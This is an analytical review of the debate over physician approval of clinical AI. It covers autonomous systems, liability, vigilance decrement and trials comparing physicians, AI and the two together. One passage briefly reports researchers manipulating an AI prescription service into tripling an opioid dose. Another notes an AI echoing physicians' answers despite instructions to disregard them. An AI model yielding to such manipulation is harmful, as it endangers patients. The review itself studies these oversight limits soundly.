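Wachter (2026) published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They argue that the study tested people passing on someone else's symptoms, not patients. A participant might read that the headache was the worst of the patient's life and type only "bad headache". They think a person who had that headache would have told the AI how bad it was. They also cite AMIE and the Cedars-Sinai study as evidence that AI can take a history itself.

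They are probably right that the design loses some information that a real patient would supply. But participants also dropped information that the LLM gave them. In most conversations it mentioned a relevant condition, which participants often left out of their answer. A real patient given a list of possible causes would also have to decide which to act on. Real patients can also play down a symptom out of fear or because they think it is normal.

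The study is better evidence about general chatbots than about autonomous AI. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a system that asks its own questions in a fixed order and ends with one clear instruction might avoid much of the trouble. But the results mean that nobody can infer a system's safety for patients from how well its LLM answers written cases. A developer who wants to leave out the clinician would have to test the whole system with ordinary patients who type to it and then decide what to do.

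Wachter also compares physicians to doormen. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but expensive buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Physicians likewise do things that a list of five tasks leaves out, such as telling patients they are dying. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone, whereas physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They compare physician review to letting people drive cars with safety features, and say such cars kill 70 percent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

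The driving comparison assumes that AI can practice medicine safely on its own, which is still unproven. Waymo's cars have a record on real roads, but autonomous AI physicians have almost no record in real clinics. The number of misdiagnoses shows that physicians often fail, but not that AI would have done better with the same patients. Still, the doorman argument does little to defend mandatory approval, because a physician can break bad news well without having the power to overrule the software that read the biopsy. Parsons and Rodman's accountability argument is a more direct reply to Emanuel and his co-authors, who think accuracy largely settles the matter. According to UVA Research News, Parsons and Rodman mean their argument to hold however accurate AI becomes.

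### When the alternative is no physician

All of this compares AI with an available physician, but many patients don't have one. Aeon's *Who should decide the role of AI in the future of medicine?* cites an estimated worldwide shortage of around 10 million health workers by 2030. An emergency physician makes the case for these patients in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), describing people who run out of an essential drug and can't get a refill, and a urinary infection that reaches the kidneys because nobody treated it in time. The physician argues that most Americans are choosing between AI and nothing. One in three already use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and direct their care. The physician has since joined a company that sells such access.

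This argument depends much less on the AI's ability than the JAMA essay's does. An AI that is somewhat worse than a good physician could still help a woman who would otherwise go without birth control. The argument is most convincing for requests like this, where the patient knows what she needs and an error does limited harm. A patient with new chest pain would otherwise usually go to an emergency department, and a falsely reassuring AI could keep her away.

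The Oxford study weakens the argument for general chatbots, because people who used an LLM without a clinician did no better than people who had neither.

Wachter predicts in his book that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class", with AI-aided physicians for those who can pay. Rajiva Gupta, an internist near Delhi, warns in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. If the AI is as good as Emanuel expects, patients treated by AI alone would get the better care. If it isn't, poorer patients would suffer most of the errors, and a government that had bought the cheaper service might feel less pressure to train physicians.

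### Systems that already act alone

A few systems already make decisions that no physician reviews case by case. Each handles one narrow type of decision, within limits that humans set in advance.

The oldest such system, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The FDA authorized it in April 2018. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the pictures are too poor, it gives no result. It never orders treatment, so a specialist examines every patient it flags, but nobody checks those it clears. In the trial behind the authorization, which enrolled 900 patients, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) measured a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. The software would therefore have cleared about one in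 eight patients with the disease. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a missed case is less dangerous if the patient comes back the next year.

Retinal screening also provides some of the best evidence for the access argument. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22 percent of those referred. Even if a test misses one case in eight, it can find far more disease than a more accurate test that most patients don't complete.

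Oxipit's software reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. A human audits a sample of the automatic reports, according to Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, whose author works for a consultancy that has Oxipit as a client. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. It would have wrongly passed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal. Because it was this cautious, it recognized only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would have spared radiologists about 8 percent of all the X-rays. The result shows that AI can be fit to act alone on part of a task, even in radiology, the field that Emanuel and his co-authors exempt.

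UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Gupta explains that a clinician sets the target and the limits, and that the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. A 2023 randomized trial tested this kind of system, a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin at home. Patients using it reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care. The trial had only 32 patients, too few to show how often such a system causes a rare but dangerous fall in blood sugar. UpDoc has since announced a broader platform that adjusts drugs and orders laboratory tests "under physician oversight", according to a post relayed in thezvi's *AI #175*.

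Utah has gone furthest in letting AI handle prescriptions alone. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system there prescribes without a physician in the loop, and that physicians have warned of the risk to patients. Doctronic, the company that owns the system, began a pilot with the state in January 2026. Under the terms announced then, the system could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs but not start new ones. The list excluded pain drugs, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone in that class, and it had to pass uncertain cases to a physician.

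Doctronic has reported that its treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. This is the company's own figure, and it covers urgent care, not prescription renewals. A renewal is most likely to go wrong when something has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function, and the urgent care results don't show whether the AI would notice. Deliberate misuse is another danger. The Los Angeles Times piece describes researchers who manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose. A system that can only renew drugs from a fixed list, with no opioids on it, leaves much less scope for such manipulation.

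### A license for software

Emanuel and Wachter disagree about how much of medicine AI will take over, but in May 2026 they and Bergman proposed in JAMA that autonomous clinical AI should need a license, as physicians do.

Licensing would fill a gap in American rules by giving AI that works without a physician a lawful way to practice. According to the Los Angeles Times piece, the FDA's January 2026 guidance exempts some software from device regulation if a physician can independently review the basis for its advice. This exemption covers only AI with a physician in the loop. New York lawmakers have proposed treating clinical AI as something close to a person practicing medicine without a license, which might make it illegal for AI to give even basic medical guidance.

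Physicians earn a license through exams and supervised work, and a medical board can take it away. Utah's review of the first 250 prescription renewals resembles the supervised stage. But a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight, so a body that licensed AI would have to decide which updates require a new test. A fault in a widely used model could also reach far more patients than one physician's bad habit, because it could affect every clinic that runs the model on the same day.

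*Beyond the Exam*, a paper that predates the proposal, argues against relying on exams at all, because tests, simulated patients and performance dashboards can show whether an AI performs like a physician but not whether anyone can hold it accountable like one. The paper would therefore keep some decisions under human authority however well the AI scores. A license could meet part of this objection if it named a company or clinic that must answer for the system's errors. Suspending a license threatens a physician's livelihood and reputation, but software has neither, so the penalty would have to fall on the people who sell or run it.

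## The case that physician review is a weak safeguard

Emanuel and his co-authors fear that physicians will make good answers from AI worse, while other critics fear that they will fail to catch bad ones. These other critics object when regulators and hospitals treat a physician's approval as enough to make an unreliable system safe, though they don't want AI to act unchecked.

In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. They think this recommendation rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably find and correct the errors of complex AI systems. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025) contains a typical version of the rule they criticize, requiring a qualified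 clinician to evaluate and validate all clinically relevant LLM output and take full responsibility for it.

### A nodule that looks harmless

Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of an endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule, or lump, that she judges to be a benign cyst. But an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. She can accept the flag or override it.

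| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the flag | Needless biopsy, perhaps surgery | Timely diagnosis |
| She overrides it | Patient avoids a biopsy | Late diagnosis, possible legal claim |

False alarms are likely here because thyroid cancer is uncommon even among people with nodules. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of nodules are malignant, and that most of those are small, slow-growing cancers that rarely affect survival. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 nodules are malignant and the tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent. It will flag 90 cancers and 90 benign nodules, so half its flags will be false alarms. The share of false alarms will be higher among nodules that a competent specialist has already judged benign.

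If the endocrinologist accepts a false alarm, the patient bears most of the harm. The endocrinologist risks little, because a biopsy after a warning is easy to defend. Overriding the flag takes her time whatever the nodule turns out to be, since she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing the biopsy. If the flag was right, she may also be liable for the delay. So even a physician who is fairly sure the AI is wrong has a reason to go along with it.

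More careful reading would not help her, because she has already noticed the likely error. Barish and colleagues' advice to form a diagnosis before consulting the AI wouldn't help much either. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, point out that a physician who decides first avoids the dilemma only when the AI agrees. A hospital could ease the pressure by having a colleague reread disputed scans, if it was willing to pay for the colleague's time. This illustrative case shows that the power to override is worth less when using it has drawbacks for the physician, though one case can't show how often physicians give in to a flag they doubt.

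### What a busy clinic takes away

Physicians also need the means to judge an AI's output. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a commentary in which Davy van de Sande and two colleagues name four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) adds that clinicians must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information, so that they have more to go by than the AI's answer. A clinic can fall short on all of these conditions without breaking any rule.

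Lack of time is the easiest problem to quantify. Suppose a family physician sees 20 patients a day, the software produces a risk score, a suggested diagnosis and a proposed treatment for each, and the clinic sets aside an hour a day for checking them. The physician would have one minute for each of the 60 outputs. Even that hour may be more than a clinic can spare. A speaker on ReachMD, a broadcaster for clinicians, said that a primary care clinician with a typical roster of patients would already need 27 hours a day to do all the work.

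| Minutes per check | Time to check all 60 | Outputs checked in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 60 |
| 3 | 3 hours | 20 |
| 5 | 5 hours | 12 |

A physician with an hour a day to review 60 AI outputs can spend one minute on each. That is long enough to read a suggestion, but hardly enough to open the blood results, compare them with the patient's history and look up a doubtful claim. If three of the outputs are wrong, she will see all three but may recognize none of them. If she instead picks 12 outputs at random and spends five minutes on each, she will examine fewer than one of the wrong ones on average. In both cases, the clinic's records can show 60 approvals. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) warns that a nominal checkpoint like this can satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

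The physician could take longer over each review, but then the clinic would lose the time it bought the software to save. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, notes the irony that clinicians may have to review AI outputs less carefully to get the lighter workload AI promises. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors call the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

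A physician can also lose the independent information she needs to check the software's advice. If she is running late, she may read an AI-written summary of the chart and then a treatment recommendation that the software drew from the same chart. If the summary leaves out a drug allergy and the recommendation does not account for it, she will see no conflict between them. She would have to open the chart or ask the patient about allergies to find the mistake.

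Physicians will find it harder to know the AI system than to know medicine. Lawton and colleagues imagine a program that recommends when to start insulin and is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. A clinician may not realize this because she knows nothing about the training data. Careful work would not necessarily reveal the problem, since she sees one patient at a time and the pattern appears only across many. In the Lancet article *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that a single reviewer whom everyone presumes to be neutral will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

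Nearly every physician has the formal authority to refuse an AI's advice. But a clinic can discourage physicians from using that authority by requiring a written justification for each override but only a click for each approval. Physicians must also be able to act in time. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* (2026) says that clinicians need to be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of an AI-mediated decision. If the software has already sent a result to the patient, a physician who disagrees can only issue a correction.

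### Waiting for a rare error

Even in a clinic that met all these conditions, physicians would have to stay alert through long runs of correct answers. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (JAMA, 2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued that human vigilance is too unreliable to be the main protection against AI errors. Wachter later defended physicians against Emanuel, but the two views are compatible because physicians can be good at drawing out a patient's story and still be poor at monitoring a machine.

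AHRQ calls the mechanism a vigilance decrement, in which people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails and so miss the few failures that occur. In the family physician's clinic, an AI that is wrong once in 20 outputs would give her three errors a day to find. If the AI improved to one error in 1,000, she would encounter one about every 17 working days. Early experiments support this concern. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized study in which only 37.5 percent of 48 physicians said that a failing AI had got worse, even when asked directly.

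A more accurate AI can make patients safer even if physicians get worse at catching its errors. If the physician catches half of the first system's errors, 25 wrong outputs per 1,000 get past her, compared with one per 1,000 if she catches none of the second system's. The vigilance argument shows that she contributes less as the AI improves, so a hospital can't count on her to catch the remaining errors.

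### The moral crumple zone

When an error gets past the physician, she may take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the way part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained through a relief valve that had jammed open. The control room did not display the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the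 clogged pipe that set off the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and plant managers had kept the reactor running.

Emanuel could cite the same accident, because the automatic system started the pumps and the operators switched them off. Elish agrees that the operators made matters worse. But they acted on misleading information from a control room that other people had designed, and blaming them would not have fixed the display.

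Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine and call the clinician a "liability sink". English guidance says a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it, although clinicians have little control over how developers build AI systems or hospitals deploy them. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a clinician in this position. According to Lawton and colleagues, software presented as clinical support reaches the market faster and more cheaply than software presented as diagnostic.

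Besides facing lawsuits, clinicians can suffer psychologically after a patient safety incident. Many feel responsible even when the organization was at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians often recover partly by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody can explain the AI's mistake.

Physicians would benefit if liability moved to developers, so they have an interest in making this argument. Lawton, a hospital's head of clinical AI, lists himself in his declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink". But Medical Protection, which indemnifies clinicians, also doubts the value of their approval. Its *News and views* (2025) observes that its own framework relies on a clinician to sign off AI outputs, and that its legal cases show how fallible clinicians are.

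The crumple zone, in which a physician takes the blame for AI errors she had little control over, also limits Parsons and Rodman's argument from accountability. Having to answer for the result may improve a physician's treatment decisions, but it can't help her see a flaw in the training data.

### What the critics would do instead

Most of these critics want developers and hospitals to take on duties that the physician can't perform. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* assigns each task to whoever can do it. Developers define what the system is for, document its limitations and validate each update. Hospitals test it locally, train staff, monitor it and respond to incidents. Clinicians interpret the output for the patient in front of them. The report of a JAMA summit on AI likewise recommends shared responsibility throughout a tool's life, according to Stanford Medicine (2025).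 Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and want the organizations that design and deploy these tools to bear liability, and communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems.

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also wants hospitals to say what the human is there to do. He told Michigan Law that explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different task from double-checking its accuracy. He also doubts that review makes sense everywhere. A clinic with no ophthalmologist gains little from a tool that does the work of one if an ophthalmologist has to confirm every answer. In the long run, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision. His position is close to Emanuel's, though he argues from the shortage of capable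 reviewers rather than, as Emanuel does, from the superiority of AI.

Hospitals could also reserve physician review for the cases where it adds something. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate MRI system that, like Oxipit's X-ray software, rules out disease cautiously and leaves uncertain cases to a radiologist. If the family physician's software did the same and passed her only the 12 most uncertain of its 60 outputs, she could spend five minutes on each. This works if the three wrong outputs are among the 12, but she never sees an error the software makes with high confidence. The hospital must therefore first check how reliably low confidence identifies the software's errors.

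Lawton and colleagues propose that the AI predict the effects of each treatment instead of recommending one. For a patient with diabetes, it would predict how each option would change blood results or the risk of a heart attack. The physician and patient would then choose a treatment themselves. The physician would have no recommendation to approve without scrutiny, but she might still be unable to tell that a prediction was wrong.

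Whichever design a hospital chooses, someone still has to show that the review works. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) would ask how a human and an AI can make decisions safely together, instead of how to put a human in the loop to make AI decisions safe. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines two hospitals that draw up treatment plans with the same AI, one of them fully automatically, and asks whether oversight adds any safety or only makes people trust the AI more. A real comparison would count the errors that reached patients with and without review. Counting approvals or overrides could not show whether review makes patients safer, because a physician can override a correct output as well as a wrong one.

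### What an imperfect check is worth

Defenders of review can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. If an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and the physician catches only 30 percent of the errors, six patients still avoid a mistake. Barish and colleagues consider an effective human in the loop the best way to keep patients safe.

But, as Emanuel warned, the physician may also spoil some of the 980 correct outputs. If all errors do equal harm, review prevents more harm than it causes when

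catch rate × AI error rate > wrongful override rate × (1 − AI error rate)

In this example, the physician does more good than harm only if she overrides at most five correct answers in 1,000 cases. If the AI erred in 200 of 1,000 cases, the same catch rate would prevent 60 errors, and she could override up to 59 correct answers. A weak check is therefore most useful when the AI is poor. It is also worth keeping when a wrongful override leads to one extra blood test but a missed error could kill the patient.

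*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3 percent of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. Abulibdeh and colleagues would call this demand part of the problem, since they think review offers more "symbolic reassurance" than protection.

Physician review can do harm if it reassures a hospital enough that it tests its software less thoroughly. Suppose lax testing lets the AI's error rate double from 20 to 40 in 1,000. A physician who catches 30 percent of the errors leaves 28, more than the 20 that a well-tested system would make with nobody checking it. A hospital that tested thoroughly and kept the physician would have 14, provided she introduced none of her own.

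## Whether physicians with AI do better than either alone

These calculations depend on how often physicians correct an AI's answer and how often they make it worse. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving the same cases to physicians alone, to an AI alone, and to physicians who can consult the AI. Supporters of physician review hope that physicians with AI will do better than either alone. People often confuse this with the much easier test of outperforming physicians alone, which physicians with AI can pass even if the AI would have scored higher by itself.

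### Two trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. About half were residents, who are still training in a specialty. The researchers randomly chose 25 physicians to use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other 25 had only their usual references. The cases came from real patients but had never appeared in public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

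For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored each part without knowing which group the answer came from. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. When the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, it scored 92 percent. GPT-4 could apparently have raised the physicians' scores a great deal, but having access to it made little difference.

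But the trial was small. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, its data are consistent with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4's score when working alone comes from three runs through six cases, and its lead over physicians without AI could be as small as 2 points or as large as 30.

Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. Goh and colleagues suspected that the physicians wrote weaker prompts, since they had to improvise while the researchers had refined their own over several attempts. Physicians may also have stuck to a first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

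The same group found a clearer benefit in management reasoning, where there is often no single right answer. A 2-centimeter lung nodule found by chance might call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to come back, or for repeat scans in a patient with little time to live. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five such cases, each revealed in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent on average, and those without it scored 35.7 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, about the same as the physicians who used it.

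Scores in the 40s don't mean poor care, because the scoring credited every answer a panel of experts considered reasonable and had no pass mark, according to the trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). It also deducted nothing for wrong answers, which favors longer answers. The benefit of GPT-4 was 6.5 points after the usual statistical adjustments, but it fell to 3.7 points when the researchers also adjusted for answer length. Graders rated 7.7 percent of the answers written with GPT-4 as potentially causing severe harm, compared with 7.5 percent of those written without it. GPT-4 seems to have helped physicians think of more things to do, but not to avoid the worst mistakes. Physicians who used it also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

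### Who should answer first

If physicians didn't know how to get good advice out of GPT-4, better software might do it for them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this idea in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the six cases and the scoring from the 2024 diagnosis trial. They gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions but did not retrain it. The physician and the AI each analyzed the case. The software then showed where they agreed and disagreed, criticized each diagnosis and invited the physician to discuss it.

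Seventy physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then showed the AI their answers and could revise them. The table compares the results with those of the two earlier trials. The trials used different tasks and summary measures, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

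| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Physicians in both groups did better with the AI than physicians without it. Neither group beat the AI working alone, although the differences from its score were small enough to be due to chance.

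The 75 percent figure comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who later revised them, so those physicians served as their own comparison. Some would probably have improved a little just by looking at a case twice, but that can't explain the result of the other 27, who gave only one set of answers.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the software's design, because physicians without AI and the AI alone each scored about the same in both trials. This is plausible, but a larger share of physicians in the later trial already used generative AI at least once a week (27 of 70, compared with 8 of 50 in the earlier one). Comparing two trials a year apart can't show whether the improvement came from better software or more practice.

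The order of the answers matters for the plausibility check. Barish and colleagues want physicians to reach their own diagnosis before they consult an LLM, and some designers build this into the software, an approach called cognitive forcing. In this trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher overall than those who made their own diagnosis first, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10, and the difference could be chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the two parts that would most affect a patient.

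One likely reason is that the AI copied the physicians. When it analyzed a case before seeing the physician's answers, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in only 3 percent of sampled cases. When it received those answers along with the case, the share rose to 48 percent, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A seemingly simple remedy is for the software to let the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and to hide the result until the physician has committed to a diagnosis, but the trial did not test this.

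The trial also favored the AI-first order because the AI was right most of the time, so physicians who relied on it usually gained. Experiments that give physicians deliberately bad advice could test whether they do better by thinking first when the AI is wrong. Even with a good AI, some physicians lost points. Among those who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

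### Questions meant for a specialist

These three trials used GPT-4 and a handful of cases. A larger comparison uses a much newer model and questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) turned 100 such questions into a test, changing details to keep the patients anonymous. Panels of physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, from ordering a blood test to prescribing a particular drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

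A plan can fail this test by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something the patient needs. The score, called F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A physician who recommends one excellent test and forgets everything else has perfect precision but poor recall. The researchers also weighted each action by the harm at stake, so a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

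In a randomized study in April 2026, 101 fully qualified generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of these cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The physicians scored higher with access to AI, whether GPT-5.4 or a tool of their choice, but they still scored below the leading models working alone.

Many of the physicians hardly used the AI. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better plan. When Wu and colleagues read the conversations, they found many appropriate recommendations that physicians had seen but left out of their plans. Physicians also thought of appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. The researchers merged the two lists afterward and found that if physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have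 scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or GPT-5.4's advice as they had used it.

The marking method probably widened the gap between physicians and AI. Another LLM marked the plans. It agreed with physician markers about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. A physician may not write down, for example, that a patient should return if the symptoms get worse. The physicians were told to write complete plans, but Wu and colleagues concede that some may not have considered it their job to give all of this advice.

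The leading models' higher scores don't make them safe either. Depending on the model, following its recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent. More than four in five of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, which a hurried reviewer would struggle to catch because everything the AI did include may be correct.

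### Emergency patients in Boston

The strongest recent claims for AI alone are based on real medical records. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) describes an experiment using records of patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the information available when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), when an emergency physician saw them, and when the hospital admitted them. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they usually said they couldn't tell.

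The analysis published in *Science* covers 76 patients. At triage, o1 listed the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the two physicians, according to epocrates. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), used 79 cases and reported slightly different figures. There, the gap had narrowed by the time of admission, to 79.7 percent for o1 against 75.9 and 68.4 percent for the physicians.

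o1 did best relative to the two physicians when the record contained the least information. This is the opposite of what the argument from missing information would lead one to expect, but the physicians, like o1, only read the record, so they lacked the advantage of meeting the patient. The experiment is good evidence against having a physician who only reads the record approve an AI's diagnosis, and weaker evidence about a physician at the bedside. Two physicians are also a small sample.

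Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the study but objected to the press release. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the task did not involve making decisions in real time or managing patients. Brodeur and colleagues had made a similar point. In an emergency department, the urgent questions are often how sick the patient is, where the patient should go and what to do at once, and a physician can answer these correctly without yet knowing the exact diagnosis.

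Brodeur's team also tested a preview version of o1 on the cases from the two GPT-4 trials, and the results show how quickly those trials have become outdated. On the management cases, the newer model had a median score of 86 percent, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4 alone, 41 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 34 percent for physicians without it. In 2024, then, physicians with GPT-4 managed these written cases about as well as GPT-4 alone. No physician in the experiment used o1, so we don't know whether physicians with o1 would also match the model's score. On the diagnostic cases, the newer model's 97 percent was not significantly better than GPT-4's 92 percent, which had left little room for improvement.

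The scoring may explain some of the jump on the management cases. A model that lists every sensible option will score well on a scale that rewards each reasonable answer and ignores wrong ones. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response to the Science paper, allenlimd argues that the gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. A fairer comparison would limit everyone to the same number of recommendations and deduct points for harmful ones, as the NOHARM test does.

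### How a pair falls short of its better member

A physician working with an AI rarely does better than either alone, even if physicians know things that the AI misses. To see why, suppose a physician working alone gets 75 of 100 cases right and an AI gets 87 right, roughly as in Everett's trial, and their errors only partly overlap.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Cases right after the physician decides |
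|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | 65 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 11 |
| Only the physician | 10 | 9 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

This physician keeps nine of the ten correct answers she would have lost by following the AI, but accepts only half of its 22 corrections. She ends up with 85 correct answers, which is 10 more than before and 2 fewer than the AI. To beat the AI while keeping those nine answers, she would have to accept at least 14 of the corrections. A physician who always chose correctly between the two answers would get 97 right. But this physician just sees 32 disagreements, with nothing to show which ones she is right about.

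The example also shows why the physician's skill relative to the AI matters so much. The pair could not outscore the AI if she were never right where it was wrong, even if she judged perfectly when to follow its advice. If she were better than the AI, ignoring its advice would do less harm to the pair's score.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whom Emanuel and his co-authors cite, analyzed 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs also did worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as a text. Diagnosis is mostly a decision, while writing a management plan involves both deciding and creating, which may partly explain why GPT-4 helped more with management. However, the experiments date from before mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about people working with today's LLMs.

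*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two newer analyses, both from 2026, that focus on medicine. On average, LLMs helped clinicians on several measures of diagnosis, but the benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the study design. The evidence also had a substantial risk of bias, including publication bias, which arises when disappointing results go unpublished. The true average gain could therefore be smaller than the published studies suggest.

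A study of rare hormonal disorders shows that the result depends heavily on which physician uses the AI. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested an AI called PULSE on 82 difficult cases. PULSE ranked the right diagnosis first in 57.3 percent of them, compared with 65.9 percent for a senior specialist, 34.6 percent for junior specialists and 23.4 percent for residents. When five of the junior specialists reconsidered the cases with PULSE's answers, all five improved. Each corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their wrong diagnoses, but they also sometimes replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

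PULSE's advice was clearly useful to these junior specialists. The senior specialist had less to gain and more to lose from deferring to it, but there was only one senior specialist, whose lead over PULSE was small enough to be due to chance. A rule that requires "a physician" to review the AI's answer doesn't distinguish between junior and senior specialists.

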